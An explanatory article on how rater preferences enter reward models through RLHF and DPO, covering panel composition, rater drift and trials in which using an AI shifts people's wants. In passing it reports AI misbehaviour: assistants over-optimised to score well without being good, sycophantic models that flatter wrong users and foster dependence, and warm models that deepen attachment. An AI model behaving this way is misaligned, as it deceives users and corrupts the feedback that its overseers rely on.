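# Whose preferences should shape reward models when raters' values shift through exposure

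## How do raters' values get into a reward model?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as language models, programs that continue a text by predicting its next words. Predicting text well does not by itself make a program helpful or safe, so developers then have people compare its answers and train it towards the ones they prefer. This stage is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A rater is anyone whose judgment of an answer becomes training data, whether a contractor or a user who clicks on the better of two replies.

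A person who has used a terse assistant for six months may like terse answers more or less than at the start, and may disagree with someone who has just tried one. A developer who collects both people's judgments has to decide, openly or by default, how much each should count. The two people differ in exposure, meaning whatever experience a rater has had of an option, from reading one example to months of use. A status-quo rater has experienced only the option now in place and judges the alternative from a description or a brief sample. An experienced rater has used both. Experienced raters often know more, but living with an option can also weaken their complaints about it or make it feel like their own.

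### From comparisons to scores

InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is a convenient example because its developers described each step in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). They hired about 40 contractors to rank answers to prompts, many of which customers had typed into earlier versions of the system. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt. Ranking four answers gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the roughly 33,000 prompts in the training set yielded many more comparisons than prompts. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and because qualities such as tone have no single correct version to copy.

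Each comparison leaves a short record: the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected one. A reward model is a model trained on such human judgments to give any response a score. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that treats a rater's choice as partly random and makes its odds depend on the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

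Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores, and the right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a 50% probability that a rater prefers A. If A scores one point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Conversely, if raters prefer A with frequency p, the score difference r(A) − r(B) is ln(p / (1 − p)).

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They then adjust the parameters until the scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only the differences between scores affect these probabilities, so adding ten points to every answer's score wouldn't change any predicted choice. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and comparisons alone can't show that a rater thought both answers were bad.

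The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains the assistant to give high-scoring answers more often. A penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is imperfect and too much training on its scores will teach the assistant to write answers that score well without being good.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the assistant's probabilities directly from raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with an implicit score that depends on how much training has raised an answer's probability, so it has the same problem with mixed panels of raters.

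### One score for a mixed panel

The standard record of a comparison does not identify the rater. Liu and colleagues note that the formula assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism, so it treats any disagreement between them as noise around a single true score difference. Even if the raters belong to two camps, fitting the formula still produces a single score difference.

An example with invented figures shows how the mix of raters affects the scores. An assistant currently answers in style A, and its developer is considering style B. Status-quo raters prefer A 70% of the time, while experienced raters, who have used both styles for months, prefer it 20% of the time. If status-quo raters supply 70% of the labels, A wins 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 55% of comparisons, and the fitted reward model scores it ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20 higher than B. If each group supplies half the labels,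 A wins 45% of comparisons and scores about 0.20 lower than B.

| Status-quo / experienced raters | Labels preferring A | Fitted score difference (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 70% | +0.85 |
| 70 / 30 | 55% | +0.20 |
| 60 / 40 | 50% | 0 |
| 50 / 50 | 45% | −0.20 |
| 0 / 100 | 20% | −1.39 |

In this example, recruitment alone reversed the result, without anyone changing their mind. Neither pooled figure, +0.20 or −0.20, describes either group, since each group has a much firmer view.

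Later training can turn a score difference of 0.20 into a large difference in behaviour. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey that treats training on feedback as a form of voting, gives the idealised solution, in which training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. A setting called β controls how hard training pushes towards reward, and so how steeply this factor grows. Suppose the assistant starts out using styles A and B equally often and β is 10. It ends up using A 88% of the time with the 70/30 panel and 12% of the time with the 50/50 panel.

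*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but never reaches the reward model as input. In its example, a college-admissions chatbot has mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training cuts back the advice that poorer students depend on. A rater's exposure is hidden context in the same way as income.

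Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the pooled fit ranks answers by Borda count, an old voting rule that orders answers by their average chance of beating the other candidates. With two candidates this amounts to counting labels, which can favour a different answer than averaging how much people care. In a panel with 39% experienced raters, A wins 50.5% of the labels, so the fit favours A. But if the table's figures for each group alone measure strength of preference, their weighted average is −0.02, which favours B, because the experienced raters feel more strongly. The two methods disagree only over a narrow range of panel mixes in this example, but the underlying limit is general. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences, and DPO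 produces a Borda ranking too.

There is some evidence that the choice of raters matters little outside invented examples. Ouyang and colleagues split their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen group's preferences with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for the groups used in training. This suggests that swapping one contractor for another makes little difference. But the contractors had all been through the same hiring process, and the experiment did not compare people with different amounts of exposure, which is what divides the invented panel. Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves.

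In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the scores of seven open reward models with survey answers from 60 demographic groups in the United States. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to match the same groups better than others, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. This pattern may not come from raters, because developers build reward models on pretrained language models, which may have leanings of their own.

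Most preference datasets include too little information about raters for anyone to repeat the panel calculation with real data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is an exception. It links the ratings of 1,500 people in live conversations with 21 language models to a profile of each person, including their familiarity with such models. Of these people, 61% were somewhat familiar with them, 28% very familiar and 10% not at all. A developer could fit separate scores to these groups, but they would match status-quo and experienced raters only loosely. Knowing language models in general is different from having lived with a particular style of answer, and PRISM's participants judged replies from models instructed to stay under 50 words.

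Two years later, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 of the same people for a blind test of two models. One was trained with DPO on everyone's pooled preferences, and the other was adapted to each person's own. The personalized model did only marginally better. Perhaps people want much the same things from an assistant, in which case pooling loses little. But the personalized model relied on preferences from two years before, and some of those may have been out of date.

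### Five things a changed label can mean

So far we have assumed that each rater's preferences stay fixed. Suppose instead that a rater picks style A over style B in January, works with style B for six months, and picks B when shown the same pair in June. The change has at least five possible explanations.

A rater's preferences may shift because she has better information about the options. A tenant chooses the flat with the balcony over the one at the back, then switches after a night of hearing the bar downstairs. She wanted quiet all along but was wrong about which flat offered it. Similarly, a rater who wanted correct answers all along may start to prefer the short ones after finding out over six months that they are more often correct.

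In preference discovery, a person lacks knowledge of their own preferences. For example, a man who has refused olives since childhood eats one at a friend's house and discovers a taste for them that he already had but had never tested.

A real change of values is harder to describe as learning. Suppose someone who always chose jobs by salary has a child and now chooses them by when the working day ends. This person might well say that the earlier choices were right at the time.

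Scale recalibration changes the scores a rater gives without changing how much they value what they are rating. A traveller gives a plain, clean hotel nine out of ten, stays somewhere grand, and then gives an equally plain hotel seven despite enjoying it just as much. Forced choices offer some protection, because a traveller who marks every hotel down by two points will still rank any pair the same way. The protection fails if a developer constructs a comparison from two ratings given on different dates. It can also fail if the instructions depend on a vague word. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another, and that consistency checks will miss this because each rater applies their own meaning consistently. If one rater's understanding of the word changes,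 their label can flip even though what they like has not changed.

Last, the rater may have adapted to B or become attached to it. People who change keyboards often find the new one awkward for two weeks, but after three months they find the old one awkward, even though neither keyboard has improved. Status-quo raters may likewise prefer A partly because they are used to it, so this gives no general reason to trust one group over the other.

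The June record is identical in all five cases. It shows the same prompt, with B preferred and A rejected, so training makes the same adjustment each time, raising B's score relative to A's. Yet the cases should be handled differently. A label based on better information should replace the old one, and a discovered preference probably should too. If the rater has recalibrated, the ratings should be rescaled and the assistant left alone. If attachment caused the change, there is no more reason to use the June label than the January one. And if the rater's values have really changed, the developer has to decide whether to serve the earlier values or the later ones.

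A sixth possibility is that the rater never had a view. Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored an identical exchange more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found 44 and judged that 25 reflected no real opinion. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. PRISM's data collection lasted a month, so long exposure cannot explain that spread. Raters may also drift in a steady direction, but that is a separate question.

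*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices show how opinion on a pair of responses divides overall, but not why. An even split could mean that every rater picks at random, that the raters form two firmly opposed halves, or that nobody has a preference but the interface requires an answer. More labels of the same kind would not help to tell these cases apart, which requires letting raters abstain and repeating questions to the same person.

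Asking each rater the same question twice would reveal the two groups in the invented 70/30 panel. Suppose each status-quo rater picks A 70% of the time and each experienced rater picks it 20% of the time. Labels from two different raters then disagree 49.5% of the time, while two labels from the same rater disagree 39% of the time. If every rater had the same 55% chance of picking A, both figures would be 49.5%. But the proof assumes that each rater's type stays the same between answers. If a rater's preference changed after six months with style B between the two questions, that assumption would fail, and the calculation would count the change as noise.

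A developer would have to collect more than the rater's choice to tell the five meanings apart. Giving January's rater the relevant facts, without the six months of use, would show whether information was enough to change the answer. Returning June's rater to style A for a while would show whether the preference follows whatever is most familiar. Neither test helps much in distinguishing a discovered preference from a new one. Asking the rater may not settle the question either, because the preferences they hold in June could affect how they remember what they wanted in January.

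## Do raters' standards change while they rate?

A contractor who compares an assistant's answers for a month is exposed to far more of its output than most users are, and may finish with a different standard from the one she started with. Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how the same rater judges the same or equivalent items. It matters because training treats labels from the first and last weeks as evidence about the same preferences.

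Raters often judge an item differently when they see it again. It is harder to show that their judgments shift in a consistent direction, and most of the evidence comes from tasks other than comparing an assistant's answers.

### How to tell drift from noise

Falling agreement between raters can be a sign that their standards are changing, but it has other possible causes. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of the southern African language Setswana, label the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in seven batches. Agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests fatigue. As university deadlines approached, the students also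 labelled the same tweets at increasingly different times. Agreement was 0.98 on tweets that all three labelled within a minute, and 0.65 on tweets they labelled more than a day apart. Nobody labelled the same tweet twice, so the data can't show whether anyone's standards changed, or whose.

A better design, known as test-retest, shows the same person the same items again and measures how often she gives the same judgment, which is called intra-rater agreement. Random order matters because if the worse answers all came late in the job, a steady rater would seem to have become stricter. A gap in time lets the rater forget her first judgment, and mixing the repeats with new items makes them harder to recognise. Few researchers use this design. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, of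 which only 56 reported this kind of reliability.

Even intra-rater agreement can miss drift, because it doesn't measure the direction of the changes. Suppose a rater twice judges 100 pairs of answers, one terse and one long, and changes her mind on 25 pairs. Her intra-rater agreement is 75% whichever answers she switches to. If 13 changes favour the long answer and 12 the terse one, her overall taste has hardly moved. If 22 favour the long answer and 3 the terse one, she has probably drifted, since a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 6,000 tries.

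Even a consistent shift in her ratings doesn't prove that her standards changed. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) repeats a warning from Klaus Krippendorff, who developed a common measure of agreement, that repeat ratings also reflect carelessness, distraction and slackening from tiredness. A tired rater might favour terse answers because they are quicker to read. Items with an obvious right answer can help to detect tiredness. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), for example, asked annotators how similar two responses were and included some identical pairs. A rater who starts to fail such checks is probably tired.

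### Before and after a month of labelling

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 people as they labelled 1,021 AI-written dialogues in which someone tries to influence a teenager. Ten were experts (psychologists or communication specialists), and 15 were adolescents, parents and teachers. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week and about 174 others over the next two weeks, then labelled the original 30 again from scratch. Five people labelled each dialogue, so the study has before-and-after labels for 150 dialogues.

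The annotators chose from a list of 20 influence techniques, such as flattery. They also described in their own words what the influencer intended, how the target reacted and what might follow if the target gave in. The table gives the average number of entries per dialogue, with agreement between annotators in the last row.

| | Experts, before | Experts, after | Non-experts, before | Non-experts, after |
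|---|---|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 2.06 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 2.51 |
| Reactions | 1.40 | 1.83 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Intentions | 1.49 | 1.91 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Consequences | 2.28 | 3.27 | 2.45 | 2.51 |
| Agreement (1 = perfect) | 0.383 | 0.405 | 0.290 | 0.286 |

Experts listed 43% more consequences the second time, while non-experts' counts all barely changed. Across both rounds, the 25 people applied almost the same number of technique labels (1,821, then 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of a technique's original labels. Use of the broad category "liking" fell by 25%, and use of the more specific "labeling" rose by 46%.

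In a second round of rating, annotators agreed only moderately with their own earlier ratings, scoring 0.51 on average among experts and 0.39 among non-experts. Agreement between different annotators rose from 0.319 to 0.327 overall, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Annotators took 5.9 minutes per dialogue instead of 6.6 and felt more certain of their answers, but they also found the second round more demanding and rated their own performance lower.

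Markiewicz and colleagues interpret these changes as growing competence, especially among people who were already experts. The task has no answer key, so they tested this interpretation by comparing how well models performed with early and late labels. They gave 30 labelled examples to the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 and measured how far its answers overlapped with the annotators' majority labels on the main set of dialogues. The overlap was 0.521 with early labels and 0.536 with late ones. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.268 when trained on the early labels and 0.275 when trained on the late ones.

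These gains are small, and they don't show that the late labels were more accurate. The same annotators labeled the test set after finishing the first round. If their standards shifted early in the job, their late labels would match the test labels better whether or not the shift was an improvement. The researchers also held a session after the first round to clear up misunderstandings, so the test labels may reflect that session as well as practice.

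### Repeats that showed little drift

Raters' judgments looked steadier in a study of writing style that used hidden repeats. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) examined the phrase "rather than", which is about seven times as frequent in recent language-processing papers as in those from 2019. Two of the researchers each judged whether 1,000 uses of the phrase annoyed them, without knowing which papers the uses came from. They worked in two batches, each with 40 early items that reappeared later in disguise.

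One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which looks like noise. The second changed two labels to "annoying" and none from it, which is too few to show a trend.

But each repeat came from the same batch as the original, so this check couldn't detect a change between batches. The second annotator found 5.6% of the 2026 uses annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day. The rate didn't rise within either batch. The first annotator's rate was between 11% and 12% in both batches but reached 18% in a later set, and this annotator reported becoming more sensitive to the phrase. The percentages come from different sets of items, so chance may account for some of the rise. Repeating first-batch items in the second batch would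 have been a better test.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, a study of response similarity, had annotators rate some pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. It reports that every repeat rating fell within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This suggests stable judgment, although the ratings of someone who had become one point stricter about everything would also fall within that range.

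Labels were much less stable over much longer gaps in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026). An expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The reader did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The boundaries fell in similar places, with agreement of 0.47 to 0.73, but agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. Unfamiliarity with the labels can't explain this, because the reader had devised them. One person is a very small sample, but the result suggests that a rater might keep noticing the same differences between two answers while changing her mind about which differences matter.

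### Why standards might move

Raters' standards change partly because people work out what they want by looking at examples. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*, after watching nine professionals use a tool for checking language-model output. GPT-3.5 had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each tweet, and the participants marked its answers good or bad. Their marks helped the tool choose automatic checks for the remaining answers.

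Participants needed criteria to grade, but they changed those criteria as they graded. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one said. Five of the nine wanted to add a rule when they saw a kind of mistake they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted rules they already had. Two at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they decided to accept those in which most entries were proper nouns.

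The study is small and the model is now old. However, one participant twice marked an answer as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing it was bad. This matters for every test-retest result, because a rater who does this will have high intra-rater agreement even though her standard has moved.

A second mechanism depends on how common each kind of item is. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed people hundreds of dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some participants, blue dots gradually became rare. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when they were warned that blue dots would become rarer. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare, people began to judge milder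 cases as threatening or unethical.

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In many search tasks, people become more reluctant to report a target when they seldom see one. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, the direction can depend on whether people learn after each judgment if they were right. Raters of AI answers seldom get such feedback, because matters of taste have no correct answer, so the result with the dots may be a better guide to how they behave. If so, raters would start to object to milder faults as an assistant improved and serious faults became rare. The risk is greatest when they label single answers good or bad, since a forced choice between answers leaves less room for a general tightening of standards to affect the result. Zamaraeva and colleagues kept some 2019 papers in their second batch to reduce this risk by ensuring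 that legitimate uses would not become too scarce.

Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, suspected that standards also rise when people train an agent in real time. They thought a trainer rewards an agent for exploring at first, then marks it down for the same behaviour once she expects it to head for the goal. They used data from 50 people who had watched an AI agent learn three simple games and scored its behaviour continuously from −1 to 1, for five or ten minutes per game.

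To test this, they looked for short clips in which the agent behaved almost identically at different times. The scores often differed widely, especially in the two games that called for more exploration, but this doesn't establish that raters' standards rose. Fatigue could also explain the differences, as could events just before a clip, since each clip contained only three frames.

To correct for shifting standards, Ji and Chen compared scores only within the same five seconds, assuming that a trainer's standard hardly changes in so short a time. For the 15 trainers who had done best on cognitive tests, reward models built from these comparisons trained better agents than models built from the raw scores. Performance fell when the comparisons spanned the whole session, which fits the idea that something about the scoring changes over minutes. With all 50 trainers, however, the method did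 slightly worse than raw scores in one of the games.

### Changed standards or no settled preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have no standard to begin with, and they divide responses into four kinds. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion but replies anyway. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same policy question months apart. A constructed preference is one that a person forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so a different wording or mood can produce a different answer. A measurement artefact results from a failure of the task, such as a misread question. A genuine preference is the only kind that tends to hold across time and wording and to predict what the person chooses.

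Some people in PRISM gave conflicting ratings to identical exchanges. Of these conflicts, 25 count as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 14 of the other 19 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In a typical constructed case, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The reply may have seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. One artefact was a score of 47 for a reply that merely repeated the user's prompt. The same person scored that reply 1 elsewhere.

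These proportions apply only to ratings that conflicted by at least 15 points. In a wider search of PRISM for near-identical exchanges rated by the same person, the two ratings differed by that much in about 20% of pairs, so most ratings were fairly stable.

Ghafouri and colleagues also examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harmfulness on a 100-point scale. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

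Inconsistent raters also tended to be more lenient. Raters with above-average consistency rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did, and dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because inconsistency is linked to leniency, its effect will not simply average out as a developer collects more labels. But the result doesn't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for strictness. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models.

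The result doesn't show drift either. The measure includes only the size of the gap between two ratings, not which came first, and the PluriHarms comparisons test wording rather than time. If raters were drifting, later ratings would tend to be higher or lower than earlier ones, and the gap should widen as more time passed. A rater with no opinion would be about as inconsistent after an hour as after a month, and their ratings would show no overall direction.

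Both problems can occur in the same data. Markiewicz and colleagues' annotators agreed only modestly with themselves, so many of their judgments may have been unsettled, but the experts' longer lists and the move from "liking" to "labeling" show change in a particular direction. The two problems call for different responses. If a rater's standards have drifted, a developer can ask whether her early or late labels better represent what she wants, but if she never had a settled preference, neither set deserves much weight.

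### Suggestions from an AI

Annotators may also change their answers because they see an AI's suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowdworkers, who assigned themes to quotations from community discussions. In the main experiment, the discussions were about health and vaccination in New York. Some participants worked alone, and others saw a language model's suggested themes before choosing their own.

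Working alone, a majority of annotators applied 40% of the themes that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they could see the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. The number of quotations given the theme "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19 out of 200. The suggestions made annotators more confident that they understood the task, but did not make them faster.

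The change also made GPT-4 look much better than it was. On a standard accuracy measure from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same in both comparisons. If raters could see another model's verdict before judging an assistant's answers, a reward model might similarly learn the other model's preferences as if they were human ones.

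Each annotator worked either with suggestions or without them, so the experiment measured how far people follow advice while they can see it. To find out whether the advice had changed the annotators' own standards, a researcher would have to remove it and give them the same quotations again.

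## Does using an AI system change what people want from it?

Someone who clicks thumbs-up in ChatGPT may have talked to it every day for months. If that use has changed what they want from an assistant, the click reflects a preference that ChatGPT helped to form.

Randomised trials lasting from five minutes to four weeks have found that using an AI system can change what people want from it. Most of the changes are small. None of the trials of repeated use questioned people again after they stopped using the system, so nobody knows how long the changes last.

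### Enjoying it less, missing it more

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard an AI tried to befriend people. They used a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to a model's internal activations (the values it computes before choosing its next word) to push its behaviour in one direction. To make the vector, they generated about 16,000 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair friendly and personal and the other detached. Using Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B, they then searched for numbers that made the friendly reply more likely when added to the activations and the detached reply more likely when subtracted.

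The researchers made five versions of the same model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The warmest version joked, expressed emotions and claimed experiences of its own, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. Written instructions could have produced similar personalities, but users can persuade a model to abandon its instructions. When the researchers simulated such attempts, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of friendliness, while models steered with the vector shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

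The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census. Each person talked to one version of the AI, assigned at random, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half discussed their emotional lives and half debated UK policy. After each conversation they rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was.

In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm versions and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so slightly more than half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time.

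Helpfulness ratings were much steadier. The warm and cold versions scored almost the same on average, and the gap between them did not change reliably over the month. Topic mattered more, as people came to find emotional conversations less helpful relative to political ones.

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Engagement ratings collected on the first day would show almost three times as large an advantage for warmth as ratings collected on the last. Using the later ratings would therefore reduce the reward for warmth but not reverse it. People found the moderately warm version, at 0.5, the most appealing, and the researchers estimate that a typical model released in 2025 sits at about 0.3.

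Meanwhile, people became more attached to the AI. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a gambler may keep playing after it has stopped being fun. Kirk and colleagues measured wanting mainly by asking people each week how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and faster with the warm ones. Over the same period, people came to feel less understood by the AI, and this feeling also declined faster with the warm versions.

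Wanting rose while liking fell for 23% of participants, a pattern the researchers treat as a sign of dependency. This figure is less alarming than it sounds, because they counted any rise or fall, however small, and about 28% of people would have shown the pattern if the two measures had moved independently. Much of the rise in sadness also came in the final week, when the conversations really were ending. The comparison between versions is better evidence. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one, and about one more for every 11 among people who also discussed their emotions.

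The trial measured later preferences most directly by asking people how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a month, users of the warm versions scored 5.8 points higher than users of the cold ones, after adjusting for their initial answers. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered the same question a month later, and the version they had used made no reliable difference. This suggests that repeated use matters, but the first group answered on their last day of use and the second after a month away, so recency may explain some of the difference.

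Each participant in the main trial used only one version, so nobody judged the warm and cold models after using both. The ratings may have converged because participants' tastes changed, or because they recalibrated how they used the rating scale. For example, someone who talks to a formal assistant for a month may stop expecting charm and give the same conversation a higher score.

People's ratings of an AI system's usefulness sometimes change as they use it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people discussed relationship problems with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots used earlier conversations or a questionnaire to adapt to the user, while others had no personal information. Ratings of usefulness, competence and closeness rose at a similar rate in every group. The chatbot without personal information started afresh each day,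 so its ratings could not have risen because it was gaining information about the user from one day to the next.

After five days, participants also found it more acceptable to seek care and friendship from chatbots and to tell them intimate things. These opinions about how people should live with AI are closer to values than a rating of one product is. But Akbulut and colleagues had no group that went without AI, and answering questions about chatbot friendship every day for a week may be enough to make people more comfortable with the idea.

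### A person or a machine?

In two of that trial's groups, people also became less comfortable asking other people for advice. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how contact with an AI affects whether people choose to talk to an AI or a human.

Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned each person a partner for a five-minute text chat, regardless of their answer. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Human listeners and the AI received the same instructions to be supportive. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

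The gap appeared both among people who had first wanted an AI and among those who had first wanted a human. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experience influences later choices. They emphasise the pull towards AI, but their counts suggest that talking to a human had the larger effect. Among those who went on to talk to an AI, 68% had chosen one before the chat, and that share hardly changed afterwards. Among those who went on to talk to a human, the share choosing AI fell from 62% to 45.5%. The comparison is approximate because the second question was about a future experience and specified a stranger.

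The likely reason is that people had underestimated strangers. Before the chat, participants expected a human to be considerably more judgmental than an AI, and those who talked to a human found them less judgmental than expected. Those who talked to an AI found it more supportive than expected. Both changes seem to reflect better information rather than attachment, since five minutes is a short time to become attached. But each person learned about only one kind of partner and still had to guess about the other.

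Two people with the same initial views could therefore give opposite preference labels because one happened to try the AI first and the other the human. Nobody in these experiments tried both, so we don't know whether the second experience would cancel the effect of the first.

Prior preferences also affected how people judged the same behaviour. Among participants who talked to an AI, those who had asked for one rated the conversation more highly, although an automated analysis found the AI equally empathetic towards those who hadn't. People who choose an AI product may therefore rate it more generously than people who would rather not use it, and most feedback on deployed products comes from people who chose them.

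Five minutes is also a short time over which to measure a preference, so Shi and colleagues analysed a 28-day trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned some participants personal topics, gave others impersonal ones and let the rest talk about anything. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name both an AI and a human.

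| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Would choose AI, day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Would choose a human, day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Shi and colleagues say the shift occurred only when conversations turned personal. People who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed. They also used ChatGPT daily and answered the same questions, so daily contact or repeated surveys can't explain the shift in the other groups. But the open-ended group moved towards AI almost as much as the personal group, even though only about 10% of its conversations were mainly emotional, compared with 43% in the personal group. Either a little personal conversation is enough to produce most of the shift, or something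 else about free conversation has a similar effect. Only the personal group showed a clear fall in choosing a human.

The groups already differed on day 1, so the analysis adjusted for people's initial answers. It covers fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many did not complete the surveys or did not use ChatGPT enough. The trial measured what people said they would do and did not record whom they actually turned to. Someone who adds "chatbot" to a list of acceptable confidants may have discovered a useful option without caring any less about friends.

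### Three weeks of agreement

Sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with and flatter its users even when they are wrong, is a hard case for preference data because people often like it. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), after one conversation about a personal conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again than those who had talked to a less agreeable one. The sycophantic model also had worse effects on their judgment.

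Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues followed people for longer in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one that presented several perspectives, a challenging one that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations over three weeks. Many of the topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where automatic agreement could do harm.

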